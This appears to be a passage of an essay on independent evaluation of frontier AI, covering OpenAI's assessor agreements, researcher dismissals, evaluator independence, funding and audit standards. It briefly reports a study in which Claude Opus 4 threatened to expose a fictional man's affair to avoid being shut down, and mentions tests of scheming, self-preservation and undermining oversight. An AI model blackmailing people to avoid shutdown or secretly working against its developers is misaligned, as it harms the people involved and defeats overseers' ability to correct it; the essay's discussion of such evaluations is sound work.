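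OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
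| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

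These terms are better than some earlier ones. In June, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. OpenAI may now ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI agreed to all of this voluntarily, as thezvi points out, and calls it a first phase.

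Still, thezvi thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, the job Amodei put first. All four will study whether models stay under their developer's control. That is a reasonable priority after the summer's incidents, but it means they will all look for what an alignment researcher considers dangerous. Transluce has the best chance of exposing a built-in norm, because it will examine what OpenAI's tests cover and could report what they leave out, but it will examine only alignment tests.

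### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from the staff around them, so they need those staff to speak freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the dispute. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work.

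OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for working with evaluators or raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It added that its investigation had found more than the researchers described in their open letter, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR declined to comment. Korbak also gave a second explanation in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), saying he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

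Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could harm evaluations even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A researcher who has watched a colleague leave over contact with METR may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, or avoid the conversation. Apollo's agreement adds another obstacle, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

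A company with real secrets must be able to discipline people who leak them. OpenAI could protect both its secrets and the evaluations by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an assessor, and by promising not to fire anyone who keeps to it. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by encouraging staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic.

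### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluations. More than 100 people signed its open letter. In short, the Forum wants:

1. Independent evaluators who control what they publish, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company. The company must not own or govern them, and their pay must not depend on their findings.
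2. Several evaluators at each company, with different viewpoints and expertise, who are free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with only narrow and temporary redactions, and a direct line to the company's board.
4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
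5. Access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid private conversations with staff.

Most of these conditions would stop a company from distorting an evaluator's findings, but they would have less effect on the choice of what to test. Only the demand for several viewpoints addresses that choice, and the Forum interprets it as experts from "a range of priority risk areas", without saying who sets the priorities. The letter also protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. The Forum's own members would get much of the work under these conditions, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong.

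The signatories include both Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her work on racial and gender bias, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for warning about loss of control over AI. People who disagree about which harms matter most can therefore agree on how evaluators should work, which is one encouraging sign. That agreement would be useful if companies then admitted evaluators from both groups.

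Others doubted that access would achieve much by itself. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title. The Hugging Face investigation supports this objection. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. More access would have added to that material, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results are a good guide to how a model behaves in other settings.

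These problems make findings less certain, and more time and better tools would reduce them. But an evaluator with unlimited time might still ask only the questions its sponsor considered important.

### Several organisations, one set of values

Companies and the Forum both plan to use several evaluators, which sounds like pluralism. Whether it is depends on how much their judgements have in common. Suppose *n* evaluators each rate how serious a harm is, the ratings all have variance σ² (a measure of their spread), and any two evaluators' ratings have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average is

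σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

If the evaluators were fully independent, *ρ* would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. A panel of *n* correlated evaluators is therefore worth only as much as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. A hundred are worth about 1.25, and no number of further evaluators would raise the figure above 1/*ρ*, which is 1.25.

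Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI evaluators. It may well be high for judgements about which dangers matter, because a few funders support many of the organisations and staff move between them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that the people who measure AI work under the same competitive pressures and incentives as those who build it. Companies also influence how evaluators think about method. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways to design outside tests, which the company hoped would inform emerging standards. Much of the advice may be good, because OpenAI knows its models well, but if every evaluator follows it, they will all share one company's idea of a valid test.

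Agreement between similar evaluators still has some value. If four teams with the same donors independently find that an agent broke into a server, it probably did, and the fourth team may catch an error that the first three made. Their shared background matters more when they agree that a report should give break-ins a full chapter and discrimination only a footnote. A panel deciding how much attention each risk deserves needs people with other priorities.

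One way to get plural evaluators is to let affected groups choose an evaluator. A patients' association, for instance, could appoint one of three teams that assess a medical chatbot, with the same access and budget as the other two. The company could object to a team on security grounds but not because it disliked the team's questions. Somebody would still have to decide which groups count as affected, and a small association might not know how to recognise a competent evaluator. The other teams could advise it on that, as long as they had no vote on the appointment.

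The panel would also need a rule for combining its members' views. In the earlier example of weights, the cautious model A beats the more helpful model B only if refusing harmful requests gets more than two thirds of the weight. Suppose three evaluators give it weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. B wins a majority vote, two to one. If the panel instead averages the weights, the result is exactly two thirds, and A and B tie at 86.7 per cent. The choice of rule is itself a norm, and it can determine the result before any model is tested.

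Publishing dissents would show readers disagreements that a vote or an average hides. The evaluator who chose 0.9 could explain why a harmful answer seemed so much worse, and a reader who agreed could use that weight. The seven pathologists who reread the dioxin slides in 1990 could likewise have published their disagreements about tumours, but they settled them by majority vote.

Opponents can also test together or test each other's work. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. A company has little reason to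 go easy on a rival, so this is a good check on favouritism. But the two companies compete for customers much more than they disagree about values, and safety researchers at either one might have picked these subjects. A joint study by METR and a consumer organisation would be a better test of norms. Each could write half of the questions and set its own weights, and they could publish the results under both sets of weights.

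### Reviewing the test before anyone knows the result

Reviewers who know a study's results may judge its method by whether they like those results. Some journals avoid this by reviewing the study's design first and agreeing to publish whatever the results are. Machine-learning researchers tried a version of this at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments.

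A dispute over "scheming" tests, which look for AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, shows what early review could have achieved. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The story made headlines and came up in Congress. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July the British AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and drawing exaggerated conclusions. The institute compared them to 1970s research in which scientists thought chimpanzees had learned sign language.

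Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, told Transformer in June, before the institute's report appeared, that he had set out to make a shocking demonstration to teach people what the risks look like. His team closed off the model's other options one by one until it resorted to blackmail. This is a fair way to test whether a model can behave like this, but it doesn't show how often a model would. A reviewer who saw the design first could have asked the team to say which question it was answering and to include a version that left the other options open. By the time the institute's criticism appeared, people had already taken sides. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited it as proof that researchers designed such tests to "grab headlines".

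In November 2025 OpenAI listed "methodology reviews" of how it evaluates and interprets risk among the outside work it commissions. These come close to reviewing a test's norms, although OpenAI picks the reviewers. An evaluator can get some of the same benefit by publishing its plan, as METR did in October 2026 with a proposal for assessing alignment. When OpenAI announced an arrangement with METR a month later, it acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal. Because the proposal was public, readers could see what OpenAI had left out.

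A right of reply lets the company under test answer the findings without controlling them. Chatbot Arena's operators, for example, published a detailed response to their critics. OpenAI had much more than a right of reply to METR's June post, because the post went through its approval and it could have stopped publication. People who use a system, or are judged with it, rarely get to reply. An evaluator of a hiring tool could send its draft to the company and a group of job applicants at the same time, and print both responses.

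Critics can also run a test again with different graders, weights or conditions, as Epoch did when it retested o3 on FrontierMath. They may need legal protection as well as access. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that experts at the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", or promises by companies not to take legal action against good-faith testers. Software security already had such protections, along with rewards for people who report faults. The Forum was still asking for protection from retaliatory lawsuits two years later, which suggests progress had been slow.

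Private benchmarks are harder to rerun because critics can't regrade the answers without seeing the questions. The owner could let critics submit their own grading rules, then run those rules on the stored answers and return only the totals. MLCommons could do this for AILuminate without revealing the prompts. A patients' organisation could then find out how the chatbots rank when advice is graded on whether it is correct rather than whether it carries a disclaimer.

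### Changing who pays

The best evidence about payment comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Where the usual system continued, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent people to repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply in this group, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

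These measures reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a false report, perhaps by keeping the client, and a repeat measurement has probability *q* of exposing the report, which would cost the auditor *L*. The auditor profits on average from lying when *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *G* is $50,000 and the chance of exposure is 1 in 10, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to keep the auditor honest. If the plant can neither choose nor pay the next auditor, *G* falls close to zero, and a much smaller penalty is enough. The researchers introduced the measures together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

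Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI. Leading companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. It would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year by their 2025 estimate. A $50 million contribution would be about 70 per cent of the commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

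Such a fund would weaken an assessor's reason to please any one developer, and the Gujarat trial suggests this can make a large difference. Random assignment would be harder in AI, because only a few organisations may be qualified to test a model's knowledge of biology, and a company could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Assessors would also still need companies to grant them access, unless companies had to admit whomever the fund sent.

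Norms are a more serious difficulty. In Gujarat the state had already set the pollution limits, so the trial tested whether auditors reported honestly against them. Repeat measurements can expose a false figure but not a limit that is too high. AI assessors often have no agreed limit to measure against. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund approve a set of evaluation methods, with input from industry, academia and nonprofits. Whoever approved the methods would decide what counts as harm for every assessor the fund paid. Different sponsors at least make different mistakes at present, whereas a single fund could lead all assessors to adopt one group's priorities.

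The choice of convener makes this more likely. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the Frontier Model Forum, whose members' models the assessors would test. Frontier Model Forum (2025) regards outside assessment as especially valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold. That makes sense for dangerous abilities, but harms such as unequal treatment can occur below a threshold, and tests for them might get little of the money. The fund could correct this by reserving part of its budget for tests that civil society groups propose and the companies can't veto.

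Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will reward assessments with lower premiums. Insurers would bring their own norm, since they mainly care about harms that lead to claims. They would probably pay for tests of whether a hiring tool discriminates, because rejected applicants can sue, but not for tests of whether chatbots make millions of people slightly lonelier.

### Auditing standards and the law

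Another proposal is to make AI evaluation more like financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as using secure access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. It introduces four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited examinations of a system to continuous checks that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors.

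Readers could use these levels to judge how far to trust an audit, which current evaluations rarely let them do. But a higher level only makes the findings more certain, without widening the audit's scope. An auditor at the top level could establish beyond doubt that a company tests whether each model can help with biological weapons, as it claims, but the audit would not cover a harm missing from both the company's claims and the standard.

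Laws and public agreements have mostly dealt with access and independence. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes when developers need independent assessments. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. If developers decide what "appropriate" means, they can also influence which questions evaluators can answer.

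AB 1405, a Californian bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, another Californian bill from that year, would, as introduced, let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems if they presented a plan for keeping risks acceptable. SB 813 came closer to governing test criteria, because a public official would have to approve the plan. But the private organisation would write the plan, much as companies' experts draft European standards, so it would matter a great deal who funded the organisation.

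According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act proposed in the US Congress would create oversight independent of the AI companies and a market for it. The author expects the market to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Evaluators would have more possible customers, so none would have to please a single company. But the market would also reward them for supplying what customers want, and those customers would include the developers. Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so the head of a company that evaluators would assess is helping to shape the debate about the rules.

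NPR reports that in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented its four assessors as support for this commitment. The companies also promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. A developer, a patient and a government minister could all accept that wording but write different tests for it.
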